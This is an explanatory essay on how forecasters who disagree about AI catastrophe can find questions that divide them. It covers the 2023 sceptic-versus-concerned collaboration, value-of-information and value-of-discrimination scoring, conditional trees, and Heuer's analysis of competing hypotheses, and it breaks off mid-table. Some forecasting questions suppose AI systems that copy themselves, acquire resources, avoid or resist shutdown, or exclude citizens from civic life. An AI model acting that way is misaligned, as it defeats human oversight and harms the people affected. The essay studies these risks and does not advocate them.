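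Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that better questions may exist. Seven years of evidence may also reveal little about the seventy years that follow. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that he was saddest not to find strong evidence for the explanation that would have let events settle the argument fairly soon.

### Near-agreement over a thousand years

The groups' forecasts were much closer for a longer period and a wider range of harms. At a participant's suggestion, the organisers asked about a set of bad outcomes from AI that included extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average well-being to below 4 out of 10. The median sceptic put the chance of at least one of these happening in the next thousand years at 30%, and the median concerned participant put it at 40%.

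| When the first bad outcome happens | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| None by 3023 | 70% | 60% |

The sceptics' first three medians add up to about 40%, although their median of 70% for "none" leaves only 30%. Medians don't have to total 100%, because the middle person can be different in each row. The agreement is therefore rougher than the two headline numbers make it look.

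It also comes from two changes made at once, a wider set of outcomes and a longer period. At the end of the project, the concerned group's median for existential catastrophe by 2100 was about 170 times the sceptical group's. For the wider set of outcomes by the same date, it was less than five times as high, so the wider definition alone greatly reduced the ratio. In percentage points, however, the wider definition increased the gap from 20 to 27, and only the longer period brought it down to 10. Whether the groups mainly disagree about when AI will do harm, as Karger suggests, or about how bad it will be depends partly on which measure one prefers.

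Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that much of the dispute comes from different long-term expectations, their third explanation. Both groups thought AI would probably exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned. But they disagreed about the year by which AI would have displaced humans as the main force shaping the future. The median answer was 2045 among the concerned and 2450 among the sceptics, three of whom said it would never happen.

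In follow-up conversations, sceptics explained how centuries could pass between the two events. The last few per cent of tasks might include the most important ones, as the makers of self-driving cars have found. Robots might lag far behind software, and AI might run short of useful training data. People might also decide not to deploy powerful AI widely, or find it too expensive. The median sceptic gave that outcome a 20% chance by 2100, and the median concerned participant 4%.

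Of the project's questions, the one about displacement is closest to the subject of society after AGI. Some participants said they would not necessarily mind being displaced, so two people could agree on when displacement will happen and still disagree about whether to fear it. The question also does not cover the example claim, because if obedient AI lets a few owners ignore everyone else, humans are still the main force shaping the future, even though most of them have no part in it.

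The median concerned participant gave a 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, and the median sceptic gave 2%. Every sceptic gave a lower probability than every concerned participant. Participants also disagreed within each group about what such growth would mean. Ten of the 22 thought it would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought less likely and four saw no difference. Some reasoned that growth that fast would mean people had learned to control AI, while others saw it as a sign of AI powerful enough to be dangerous. Even if economists agreed on whether explosive growth is coming, the dispute over risk could therefore remain.

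### Different ideas of good evidence

The fourth explanation was that the groups disagree about much more than AI. Each group thought the other was making the extraordinary claim. Sceptics tended to start by observing that the world usually changes slowly and that theories about the future usually fail. Many in the concerned group started from the extinction of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived, and asked why a less intelligent species should expect to survive a more intelligent one.

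One concerned participant said the two groups start from different defaults. Sceptics multiply the probabilities of the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out, while concerned people multiply the probabilities of the things that must go right for it to survive. If each list has five independent items, each with an even chance, the first calculation gives a 3% risk of extinction (0.5^5), and the second gives a 3% chance of survival, or a 97% risk of extinction. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, so the dispute is about which list describes the world. The sceptics left this argument out when they summarised the other side.

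Each group's most informative question about the years to 2030 was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. The concerned group's question was about five well-known alignment researchers. If at least three of them halved their estimates of the risk, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall to 6%, but the median sceptic's would not change.

The evidence for this explanation is weaker than for the third, because it rests mostly on the organisers' reading of the discussions. One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary objected that a preference for long theoretical arguments is only a difference in worldview if the concerned group shows it on other subjects too, and that otherwise it might be special pleading for a conclusion the group favours. Another replied that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to argue from theory, while an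 opponent can point to the past. In that case, the groups' positions would lead to their styles of reasoning, rather than the other way round. A similar project on an unrelated subject could help decide between these possibilities, and Rosenberg and colleagues say they would like to see one.

### Does argument move people?

The 2023 project supports a conclusion only about sceptics who were already likely to resist persuasion, not about whether argument changes minds about AI in general. These sceptics had resisted persuasion before, in a tournament that encouraged others to persuade them, and the organisers chose them because their estimates were very low.

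Each side had 11 people, so each median is one person's estimate, the sixth in order. Most of the concerned participants came through the funder's contacts or the effective altruism community, so their reasoning may be more typical of one intellectual circle than of everyone who worries about AI. The study also had no comparison group of similar people who spent the same two months reading the news, so nobody can separate the effect of the discussions from the effect of GPT-4.

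The difference in effort is harder to interpret. The sceptics worked more than twice as many hours as the other group, but their median rose by only 0.02 percentage points, while the other group's fell by five. Relative to its starting value, however, each median moved by a fifth, and 15 of the 22 participants changed their estimates for some reason other than a typing error. The scientists whom Isch and colleagues surveyed usually had new data, while participants in the AI project mostly had each other's opinions. If they had already heard the main arguments, it was reasonable for them to keep their estimates.

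These objections weaken the project's findings about persuasion more than its findings about understanding. Even a small and unusual sample can show that informed people can describe each other's case fairly well and still disagree by a factor of more than a hundred, though it can't show how common that is.

People who know less about the subject do change their views. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event in March 2026. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. Before and after the event, 89 people chose a range for the probability that AI would cause extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment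 if companies developed it largely unimpeded.

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The experts' initial estimates were not noticeably higher than the newcomers', so they had as much room to rise. The pattern fits the idea that arguments most affect people who haven't heard them before. It is weaker evidence about commitment, because Kestin and Soares asked how much people had heard or read about the arguments, not how strongly they held their views. The fall among experts comes from two people.

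The newcomers may have learned something, or they may have gone along with a confident speaker, as Ben did with Ana. A survey on the same evening cannot show which happened, though a second one some months later might have helped. The audience was also far from neutral. Its median estimate was already around 50% before Soares spoke, and 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Measuring persuasion in both directions would require newcomers who hear an equally able sceptic.

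### The authors of two rival scenarios look for common ground

In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, held a two-day workshop. Attendees included Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini. They looked for disagreements about the near future that both sides held strongly, and were surprised to find none.

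Carlini then wrote a first draft of a joint article, based on conversations there and elsewhere. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Larsen, Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan revised it until they were satisfied it represented their views. The article, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, appeared in *Asterisk* in November 2025 and lists 11 points of agreement. The project had no arbiter, experiment or recorded predictions of what would change anyone's mind. It has more in common with Kahneman's long conversation with Gary Klein than with Kahneman's protocol for adversarial collaboration.

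The two most important points concern "strong AGI", meaning AI that does virtually everything people can do, just as well but faster and cheaper. Both sides agree that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that it would stop being one if strong AGI arrived within the next decade. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that their view would then have failed or lost its usefulness. Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland of *AI 2027* name no outcome that would count against their own view, although they give median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2033 and 2035 respectively. These dates were two to four years later than their medians in April 2025, a change they attributed to events and an improved model, not to their opponents.

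The other forecasts are less informative. The authors agree that AI will matter at least as much as the internet. They think it *possible* that by 2027 or 2028 AI will match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks, and none of them would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight at the end of 2029. Forecasts worded this way are easy to agree on because almost nothing would prove them wrong. A firmer forecast, that AI would not be able to discover new science independently by early 2029, was already in doubt a few months later, when Kestin and Soares could cite new AI contributions to theoretical physics.

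The authors agree about policy more than their forecasts would suggest. They all consider alignment unsolved and want people to treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. They oppose giving today's AI autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons, and they want independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and governments that can follow what AI companies are doing. They also agree that rapid, secret improvement of AI would be dangerous, though Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI improving itself would lead to superintelligence. A sceptic in the 2023 project similarly argued that a 1% chance of losing most of humanity calls for the same policies as a 25% chance. Agreement of this kind may help people who need to choose policies now more than a shared probability would.

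The failure to find near-term disagreements is harder to interpret. It fits the 2023 finding that the dispute is mostly about later years. But the sceptics and the concerned gave very different forecasts for some events before 2030, and Narayanan and Kapoor have written elsewhere that the two camps disagree even about how fast AI is spreading today. In two days of conversation, a few people may have missed disagreements that a list of precise questions would have exposed. It may also matter that the *AI 2027* authors' medians had moved past 2029, so both sides expected the next few years to look fairly ordinary.

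The Asterisk article says little about society after AGI, because Narayanan and Kapoor consider that period too distant to foresee or plan for. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years, while the *AI 2027* team thinks strong AGI will more likely than not arrive within ten years. When the article was written, the two sides were still working together on metrics that could show, early enough to matter, which future is coming. Any such metric has to differ between the two futures during years when both sides expect to see much the same things.

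## Finding questions that would divide the camps

The camps behind two rival scenarios need a question about the next few years whose answer would change what people believe about later decades, so that they can see early which future is coming. The Forecasting Research Institute has developed two ways to score such questions and tried them on the dispute over extinction from AI. The same calculations apply to claims about work or government after AGI.

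### What counts as a crux

Rosenberg and colleagues call the long-run claim in dispute U, for "ultimate question". A near-term event c is a crux for a person who would give U one probability after learning that c had happened and a different one after learning that it hadn't:

P(U | c) ≠ P(U | not c)

A question can therefore be a crux for one person and irrelevant to another. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, which contains the data and code from the 2023 collaboration, includes forecasts from a sceptic with the alias Eve. Eve gave a 15% chance that by 2030 at least half of the ten most costly cyberattacks would rely on AI and that a breach would kill or injure at least 100 people. But Eve put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 3% whether or not this happened, so the question was not a crux for Eve.

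People often use "crux" for any event that would change their minds, however unlikely it is. Rosenberg and colleagues call such events red flags if they would raise the estimate of risk and green flags if they would lower it. One red flag for the sceptics was a pair of AI disasters within three years, the second about ten times as bad as the first. If this happened, the median sceptic would raise their estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe from 0.1% to 1.3%, but they saw only a 0.25% chance of it happening by 2030. Someone who waits until then will almost certainly learn that the disasters didn't happen, which will hardly change their view.

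### Two ways to score a question

Value of information (VOI) measures how much a person expects to learn about U from the answer to c:

VOI = P(c) × KL(P(U | c), P(U)) + P(not c) × KL(P(U | not c), P(U))

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability is from another:

KL(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

A forecaster can be scored by the logarithm of the probability they gave to whatever happened. KL(p, q) is then how much higher they would score on average by saying p instead of q, if p is right. The institute's figures use base-10 logarithms.

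The participants in 2023 stated only P(U), P(c) and P(U | c). The Forecasting Research Institute's *voivod* software has a version of the measure that needs only these three numbers. The fourth, P(U | not c), follows from them because P(U) must equal the average of P(U | c) and P(U | not c), weighted by the probabilities of c and not c.

A question has a high VOI if its answer is uncertain and would greatly change the person's estimate of the probability of U. People who are already nearly sure about U can't expect to learn much from any question, so the institute also reports VOI as a share of its maximum, which is the value of learning whether U will happen. The maximum is 0.24 for someone who gives U a 25% chance and 0.0034 for someone who gives it 0.1%.

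Rosenberg and colleagues chose a logarithmic measure because they think a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than a move from 15% to 18%. But the raw measure still gives the second move nearly nine times the weight of the first. When each move is expressed as a share of the maximum, the first counts about six times as much as the second, so shares are better for comparing sceptics with people who are worried.

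Value of discrimination (VOD) measures how much the answer to c would reduce the disagreement between two people. If their estimates of U are a and b, their disagreement is

D = KL(a, b) + KL(b, a)

and the value of discrimination is

VOD = D today − [P(c) × D if c happens + P(not c) × D if it doesn't]

The two people may assign different probabilities to c, so the institute combines the probabilities using the geometric mean of their odds. A question with positive VOD is a convergent crux for the pair, and one with negative VOD is a divergent crux. VOD is higher for questions that bring the two people closer together, regardless of which of them moves or turns out to be right.

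### A worked example

Suppose two people, A and B, disagree about the example claim that citizens will lose most of their influence within ten years of AI undercutting them in almost all paid work. As a possible crux, they ask whether, by 2032, an elected government will have used AI to outlast a long strike by its own civil servants. All the numbers are invented.

| | A | B | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
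| Chance that a government sits out a strike this way | 20% | 10% | |
| Chance of the claim if it does | 50% | 24% | 26 |
| Chance of the claim if none does | 20% | 4% | 16 |
| Chance of the claim today | 26% | 6% | 20 |

A expects the gap after 2032 to average 0.2 × 26 + 0.8 × 16 = 18 points, and B expects it to average 0.1 × 26 + 0.9 × 16 = 17 points, so both expect to end up closer together. A consistent person expects no change, on average, in their own estimate, so each expects the other's estimate to move. A, who thinks the crux is more likely than B does, expects B's estimate to average 8% afterwards instead of 6%. B expects A's to average 23% instead of 26%.

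The question's VOI is 0.015 for A (6% of the maximum) and 0.009 for B (9% of the maximum). To find the VOD, the institute's method combines A's odds of 1 to 4 with B's odds of 1 to 9 to get 1 to 6, or a probability of about 14%. Average disagreement then falls by 15%, from 0.148 to 0.125.

Measured by VOD, A and B would move closer together even if a government waited out a strike, because B's estimate would quadruple while A's would almost double. But the gap between them in percentage points would widen, so anyone who reports VOD should report that gap too.

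### Why camps that agree about the near term cannot expect to converge

A and B can expect to converge only because they disagree about the crux. The proof below is original and does not come from the institute's publications.

Suppose both people give the crux the same probability, c. Let a₁ be A's estimate of the claim if the crux happens and a₀ A's estimate if it doesn't, and let b₁ and b₀ be B's. Today's estimates must then be

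a = c·a₁ + (1 − c)·a₀

b = c·b₁ + (1 − c)·b₀

and subtracting the second line from the first gives

a − b = c·(a₁ − b₁) + (1 − c)·(a₀ − b₀)

Today's gap is therefore the average of the two possible later gaps, where a gap counts as negative if B's estimate is higher. If A's estimate stays higher in both cases, the expected size of the gap is the same as today's. If B's would be higher in one case, the negative gap cancels part of the positive one in the average, so the expected size is larger than today's.

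The example shows this. If B also gave the crux a 20% chance and changed nothing else, B's estimate today would be 8% and the gap would be 18 points. The expected gap would also be 18 points (0.2 × 26 + 0.8 × 16). The institute's logarithmic measure follows the same rule, because the divergence between two averages is never greater than the average of the divergences. In this example, it would rise from 0.109 to 0.126.

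The argument holds for any number of possible answers, including every combination of answers to a long list of questions. If two camps give the same probability to everything that could happen before 2030, no set of questions about those years can be expected to bring them closer together. They may still converge. In the example with equal odds, the gap has an 80% chance of narrowing to 16 points and a 20% chance of widening to 26, so the expected gap does not change.

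When the two people disagree about the crux, and A's estimate stays higher in both cases, similar algebra gives the size of the expected reduction:

By A's odds: (A's chance of the crux − B's chance) × (b₁ − b₀)

By B's odds: (A's chance of the crux − B's chance) × (a₁ − a₀)

In the example, these are 0.1 × 20 = 2 points and 0.1 × 30 = 3 points. A good convergent crux needs both a disagreement about the near term and at least one person whose view would change a lot. The disagreement must also be in the right direction, because if the more worried person thinks *good* news is more likely, the product is negative and the expected gap grows.

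The Forecasting Research Institute has argued informally that if one question could greatly reduce a large disagreement, the two sides would probably disagree less already. That is true when they agree on how likely each answer is, but it can fail when they don't, as an invented example in Rosenberg and colleagues' report shows. Alice puts the chance of extinction at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%. Both would say 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030 and less than 1% if it didn't. But Alice gives such growth a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%, so their whole dispute is about whether it will happen by 2030, and finding out would end it.

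Real camps seem to have few near-term questions that would divide them. In the 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters often agreed about near-term progress in AI but disagreed about extinction, and the two rival scenario teams found no strong near-term disagreement in 2025. To the extent that this near-term agreement is real, the camps have no reason to expect that waiting a few years will resolve their other disagreements.

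### The cruxes of 2023

The two groups in the 2023 collaboration did disagree about some near-term events, as their median answers to these questions show. The last three columns give each score as a share of its maximum. The figures in a row may come from different people.

| By 2030 | Chance: concerned | Chance: sceptics | VOI: concerned | VOI: sceptics | VOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% | 1.35% | 0.90% | +5.35% |
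| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 2% | 2.04% | 0.00% | +2.11% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 0.43% | 1.15% | +0.57% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 25% | 10% | 0% | 0% | +0.09% |
| The US requires tests of AI systems before release | 80% | 10% | 0% | 0% | −0.03% |
| The US adopts at least 4 of 12 proposed AI policies | 65% | 15% | 0.40% | 0.01% | −7.10% |
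| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 3% | 2.43% | 0% | −10.33% |

The question about dangerous capabilities was the best convergent crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant, counting two slightly different wordings as one question. No other question was best for more than seven pairs.

Two participants with the aliases Blake and Yael show how little even this question would achieve. They were the pair with the median VOD.

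| | Blake, sceptic | Yael, concerned | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that evaluators find the abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Risk if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |
| Risk today | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |

The institute calculated an expected reduction of about 1.2 points by applying the 5.35% fall in the logarithmic measure to the gap. Averaging the gaps directly, with the same combined odds, gives about 1.0. The result also depends heavily on whose odds are used. With Blake's odds, the expected reduction is 1.8 points, because Blake expects the evaluators to find nothing and Yael to become less worried. With Yael's odds, it is less than a hundredth of a point, because Blake would barely move whatever happened.

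Most of the convergence in the wider project would happen in the same way. If evaluators found nothing by the end of 2030, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall from 25% to about 23%. If they did find something, the median sceptic's estimate would rise tenfold to 1%, but the median sceptic gave that finding only a 1% chance.

The concerned participants thought a positive finding was much more likely than the sceptics did. The sceptics' median VOI for this question rises about 120-fold when it is calculated with the concerned participants' odds of the event. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that the camps could bet against each other on such differences.

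Disagreement about a near-term question isn't enough for its answer to change people's estimates of the risk. On the question about required tests, the groups' medians were 70 points apart, but neither median participant would change their estimate after learning the answer. The concerned participants would change their estimates a lot after learning the answer to the question about alignment researchers, but they would move further from the sceptics. They thought it more likely than the sceptics did that the researchers would become less worried, so when 2030 arrived without that news, they would probably become more worried, while the sceptics would not change their estimates.

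Economic growth ranked low because many participants saw no clear link between growth and catastrophe, and some pointed out that the United States had grown by 4% a year in the late 1990s without advanced AI. This ranking applies only to catastrophe. People who disagree about the example claim might learn a lot from economic indicators such as wages and hiring, because the claim assumes that citizens lose influence when nobody needs their work.

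A question's wording also affected its score. Both groups thought it important whether AI systems with different goals would tend to pursue the same dangerous subgoals, such as gaining resources. But the question was only whether researchers would publish four peer-reviewed examples, and one concerned participant thought these would not be very difficult to produce. The groups' median forecasts were 65% and 14%, and the question's value to the median person in each group was zero.

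With 11 people on each side, the exact order of the questions is unreliable. Rosenberg and colleagues randomly resampled their participants many times to see how much the rankings changed. The question about alignment researchers stayed near the top for the concerned group, but the order of many lower-ranked questions was mostly due to chance.

### Conditional trees

The camps of 2023 looked for cruxes together. The institute had also started interviewing people separately in 2022, using a method that *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes in enough detail for others to copy. A conditional tree is a diagram of events that might happen one after another, and it shows how much each would change the probability of a final outcome.

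The interviewees were 21 experts, most of whom worked on risks from AI, and three superforecasters. Each interview took about an hour. The interviewee first estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The interviewer then asked for events that had at least a 10% chance of happening by an early date, usually 2030, and would raise the estimate a lot if they did. The interviewee chose the best one, made it more specific, and gave a new estimate assuming it had happened. They then repeated the exercise for a later date, such as 2050, taking the first event as given, and usually once more for a date such as 2070.

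A separate team turned the answers into 75 questions with precise rules for resolving them. Eight sceptical superforecasters spent about a minute on each question, and colleagues who knew the concerned experts' views well answered on the experts' behalf. This round narrowed the questions to a short list. The superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each remaining question, and eleven concerned experts each answered a random selection.

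VOI scores for single questions can't be added, because two alarming events may be evidence of the same thing. To build a tree, the superforecasters therefore considered all 16 combinations of yes and no answers to four of the best questions. They estimated the probability of each combination and the probability of extinction if it occurred. The 2023 collaboration never asked about combinations, so nobody knows how much several of its cruxes together might have changed the participants' views.

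For comparison, the superforecasters also rated ten of the most popular AI questions on the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold. Of the 13 interview questions they rated in full, nine scored higher than all ten popular ones. Among questions resolving by about 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.025). Among those resolving later, they were eleven times as informative, but that difference was not statistically significant.

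The best interview question for 2030, for both the superforecasters and the experts, was about government. It asks whether AI systems in some country will exclude many people from ordinary civic life, for example by keeping 5% of adults from voting in a national election or freezing the assets of 1% of the population for over a year. For the superforecasters, it had 3.55% of the maximum VOI, compared with 0.28% for the best question from the forecasting sites, which asked whether OpenAI would announce that it had solved the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence.

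This comparison shows that popularity is a poor guide to how informative a question is. It doesn't show that interviews are better than other deliberate searches, because people on forecasting sites choose questions that interest them, while the interviewees could win $1,000 for an informative one. The averages also depend on very few people. One respondent accounted for much of the score of the question about civic exclusion, and every question had at least one respondent who learned little or nothing from it.

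The quick filter worked badly. The superforecasters' highest-scoring question, about AI causing large-scale deaths and governments failing to respond effectively, did not pass it and reached the full survey only because the researchers added it later. The experts' second-favourite question for 2030 was one the researchers had picked at random from the bottom half of the list to check the filter.

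Another weakness is the labor involved, since the method took more than 20 interviews and a team of question writers. McCaslin and colleagues suggest holding shorter interviews, taking one or two questions from each, and using language models to help draft them. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) opened ten of the questions to public forecasting.

The interviews were designed to find questions with high VOI, so the answers would teach people something but might not bring opponents together. To find a crux for two particular camps, researchers still have to ask both for their forecasts and calculate the VOD.

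### Do people know what would change their minds?

All these scores depend on people predicting what they would believe if something happened. These predictions can be wrong. Some concerned participants in 2023, for example, misjudged how new policies would affect their beliefs.

Their answers could also change with more thought. After about ten minutes on the question about two escalating AI disasters, the median concerned participant said the disasters would raise the risk to 37%. After about an hour on nearly the same question, the median was 17%, below their usual estimate, so the disasters had become a sign of lower risk. Individual answers to the longer version ranged from 6% to 90%.

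Some of this variation may come from different readings of the question. When asked about a law on AI passing, one participant may consider only whether the law would reduce risk, while another may also consider that AI might have become alarming enough for politicians to act. If the question is whether an AI will resist being shut down, a worried person may picture a system that defies a government, while a sceptic may picture a minor incident that only technically counts. They would then seem to disagree about what the event means, although they might react the same way to the same event.

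Consistency checks catch some mistakes. A forecaster's probability for U should be at least as high as their probability that c and U both happen, and McCaslin and colleagues' survey software prompted people to revise answers that broke this rule. Rosenberg and colleagues discarded 13 inconsistent forecasts, about 2% of the total.

Asking forecasters how they might change their minds can also improve their current estimates. One sceptic saw about a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change their forecast, and thought any change would almost certainly be upwards. They realised that their forecast was therefore too low, and raised it tenfold.

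But someone can be consistent and still be wrong about how they will react. The proof that camps which agree about the near term can't expect to converge has the same limit. It shows only what follows from people's stated beliefs, and they may later change their minds in ways none of them foresaw.

A direct test would compare what people said they would believe with what they believe once the answer is known. McCaslin and colleagues propose to do this as their questions begin to resolve in 2030. Researchers could get a first result much sooner by using questions that resolve within a few months and asking the same people for new estimates afterwards.

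## Analysis of competing hypotheses

Mara and Tom could ask what today's evidence implies about the example claim instead of waiting for questions to resolve in 2030. Intelligence analysts do something similar when they infer a foreign government's plans from reports that fit several explanations. The CIA analyst Richards Heuer devised analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) for this purpose. The analyst scores how well each item of evidence fits every hypothesis and favours the hypothesis with the least evidence against it.

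### Why agencies adopted structured techniques

ACH is probably the best known of the structured analytic techniques, the written procedures that intelligence agencies teach to help analysts make their reasoning explicit and reduce bias. A US government guide sorts them into three families. Diagnostic techniques such as ACH show the assumptions and arguments behind an analysis, contrarian techniques challenge the prevailing view, and imaginative techniques help analysts think of new scenarios.

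American agencies used the techniques much more after they mistakenly reported that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. A 2004 law requires analysts to use them, according to Coulthart's dissertation, *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*. ACH was meant to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes and to explain away the rest.

Artner, Girven and Bruce (2017) point out in *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* that the agencies did little to find out whether the techniques worked. They reviewed a small sample of intelligence publications and found that the minority using a structured technique generally considered a broader range of outcomes. But the techniques were not randomly assigned, and analysts with broader questions or more time may have been more likely to choose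 them.

About a third of the 80 analysts at one agency who answered Coulthart's survey never used structured analytic techniques. Training and a belief in the techniques' value were clearly connected with how much analysts used them, but time pressure was not, even though analysts often complain that the techniques take too long.

### Heuer's eight steps

Heuer thought that analysts usually pick the answer that looks most likely, check that the evidence supports it, and stop. The same evidence may support other answers equally well. In his 1999 account, *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, he compares such evidence to a fever, which tells a doctor that a patient is ill but hardly helps to identify the illness. He calls evidence "diagnostic" if it helps to tell the hypotheses apart. His procedure has eight steps:

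1. List all the reasonable hypotheses, preferably with colleagues who have different perspectives. Drop a hypothesis if there is evidence against it, but not merely because there is none for it. More than seven may be unmanageable.
2. List the evidence and arguments, including assumptions and things that should have happened by now but haven't.
3. Draw a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. Take one item of evidence at a time and mark whether it is consistent with each hypothesis, inconsistent with it or irrelevant to it.
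4. Reword, add or merge hypotheses where necessary, and remove evidence that doesn't help to choose between them.
5. Go down each column and try to reject the hypothesis. The one with the fewest marks against it is probably the most likely.
6. Check how much the conclusion depends on a few items, and what would follow if they were wrong or misleading.
7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, including the ones that did badly.
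8. List future events that would suggest the conclusion is wrong.

Heuer illustrates the method with invented evidence about whether Iraq would retaliate for the 1993 US bombing of its intelligence headquarters. A public statement by Saddam Hussein is useless as evidence, because he might say the same thing whatever he planned. More frequent radio broadcasts to Iraqi agents are diagnostic, because they are more likely if Iraq is preparing to retaliate.

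An opponent who deceives well leaves little evidence of it, so Heuer advises analysts to keep deception as a hypothesis until they have searched for it systematically and found nothing. The sixth step also helps guard against deception. Part of the case for invading Iraq in 2003 rested on the inventions of a single informant, code-named Curveball. An analyst who had asked what would follow if Curveball was lying might have seen how much depended on him.

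The fifth step, trying to refute the hypotheses, is the most unusual. Heuer gives supporting evidence little weight because people can easily compile a long list of it for almost any reasonable hypothesis. He borrows this approach from science, where one black swan disproves the claim that all swans are white. But intelligence questions are usually about particular events, and evidence rarely rules out a hypothesis about them. Since it usually makes one hypothesis only somewhat less likely than another, the size of the difference matters.

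### When counting gives the wrong answer

Suppose an analyst wants to know whether a new factory makes weapons or fertiliser, and at first considers both equally likely. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Evidence | Chance if it makes weapons | Chance if it makes fertiliser | Marked against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lorries arrive only by day | 0.4 | 0.5 | Weapons |
| The factory advertises jobs in the local newspaper | 0.4 | 0.5 | Weapons |
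| Soldiers guard the gate | 0.6 | 0.03 | Fertiliser |

The analyst marks each item of evidence against the hypothesis under which that item is less likely. The weapons hypothesis has two marks against it and the fertiliser hypothesis has one, so the count favours fertiliser.

Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability on new evidence, gives the opposite answer. If the three items are independent under each hypothesis, the probability that the factory makes weapons is

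(0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.03) ≈ 93%.

The count goes wrong because it gives the soldiers the same weight as the newspaper advertisement. Soldiers at the gate are 20 times as likely at a weapons factory as at a fertiliser factory, while each of the other two observations is only 1.25 times as likely at a fertiliser factory. On a logarithmic scale, which turns the multiplication in Bayes' rule into addition, the soldiers should count about 13 times as much as either of the other items. Even counting a strong inconsistency twice would only produce a tie.

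The matrix also leaves out how plausible each hypothesis was before the evidence was considered, an objection raised in the National Research Council's *Intelligence Analysis for Tomorrow* (2011). If only 5% of such factories made weapons, the same evidence would raise the probability to about 40% instead of 93%, but the marks in the matrix would not change.

Analysts using ACH can also count the same evidence twice. If the same informant reported both the lorries and the advertisement, the two items may be worth little more than one. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, describe an earlier experiment in which people using ACH tended to score two perfectly correlated clues as if they were independent. They did so even more when the experimenters made the repetition more obvious.

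Heuer anticipated some of these objections. He calls the count "only a rough ranking" and tells analysts to consider how much weight each item of evidence deserves. "You, not the matrix, must make the decision," he writes. He also suggests analysts can replace the marks with the probability of seeing each item if the hypothesis is true. An analyst who started with a sensible estimate of how likely each hypothesis is, then multiplied it by those probabilities, would be using Bayes' rule.

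Software for ACH allows some weighting too. In the version Karvetski and Mandel reproduced, an inconsistent item counts 0.5 to 2 points against a hypothesis, and a very inconsistent one counts 1 to 4, depending on how credible and relevant it is. If the analyst treats all three reports about the factory as credible but gives the lorries and the advertisement low relevance, the scores are 2 points against weapons and 4 against fertiliser, which ranks the two hypotheses correctly.

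Other defenders say the matrix is mainly meant to expose reasoning. Gustafson argues in *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military* that a commander can judge an assessment better when its assumptions and the alternatives are written down. Heuer said in a 2009 lecture that the quality of the analysis is a better test of ACH than accuracy, partly because it is hard to say whether a single probability was accurate.

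These replies support using the matrix as a record, but they weaken the claim that following the steps leads to better answers. To choose the right weights, the analyst in the example must already know that soldiers at the gate matter much more than a newspaper advertisement. And a matrix shows an analyst's reasoning only if the analyst used it to reach the conclusion.

### What happened when analysts used it

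Until 2018, most experiments on ACH were too small to show much. *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) reports a larger one with 50 British intelligence analysts, who had an average of 14 months' experience. Half, chosen at random, had half a day of training in ACH and then used it on a test problem. The others worked on the problem however they liked and had their training afterwards.

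The analysts had to decide which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew that the tribes made up 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% of the population. They also had 12 clues, such as whether he used social media or wore traditional clothing, and knew what percentage of each tribe fitted each clue. By Bayes' rule, assuming the clues were independent, there was a 46% chance that he came from the second-largest tribe and a 31% chance that he came from the largest.

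| | ACH | No set technique |
|---|---|---|
| Identified all 12 clues as relevant | 92% | 68% |
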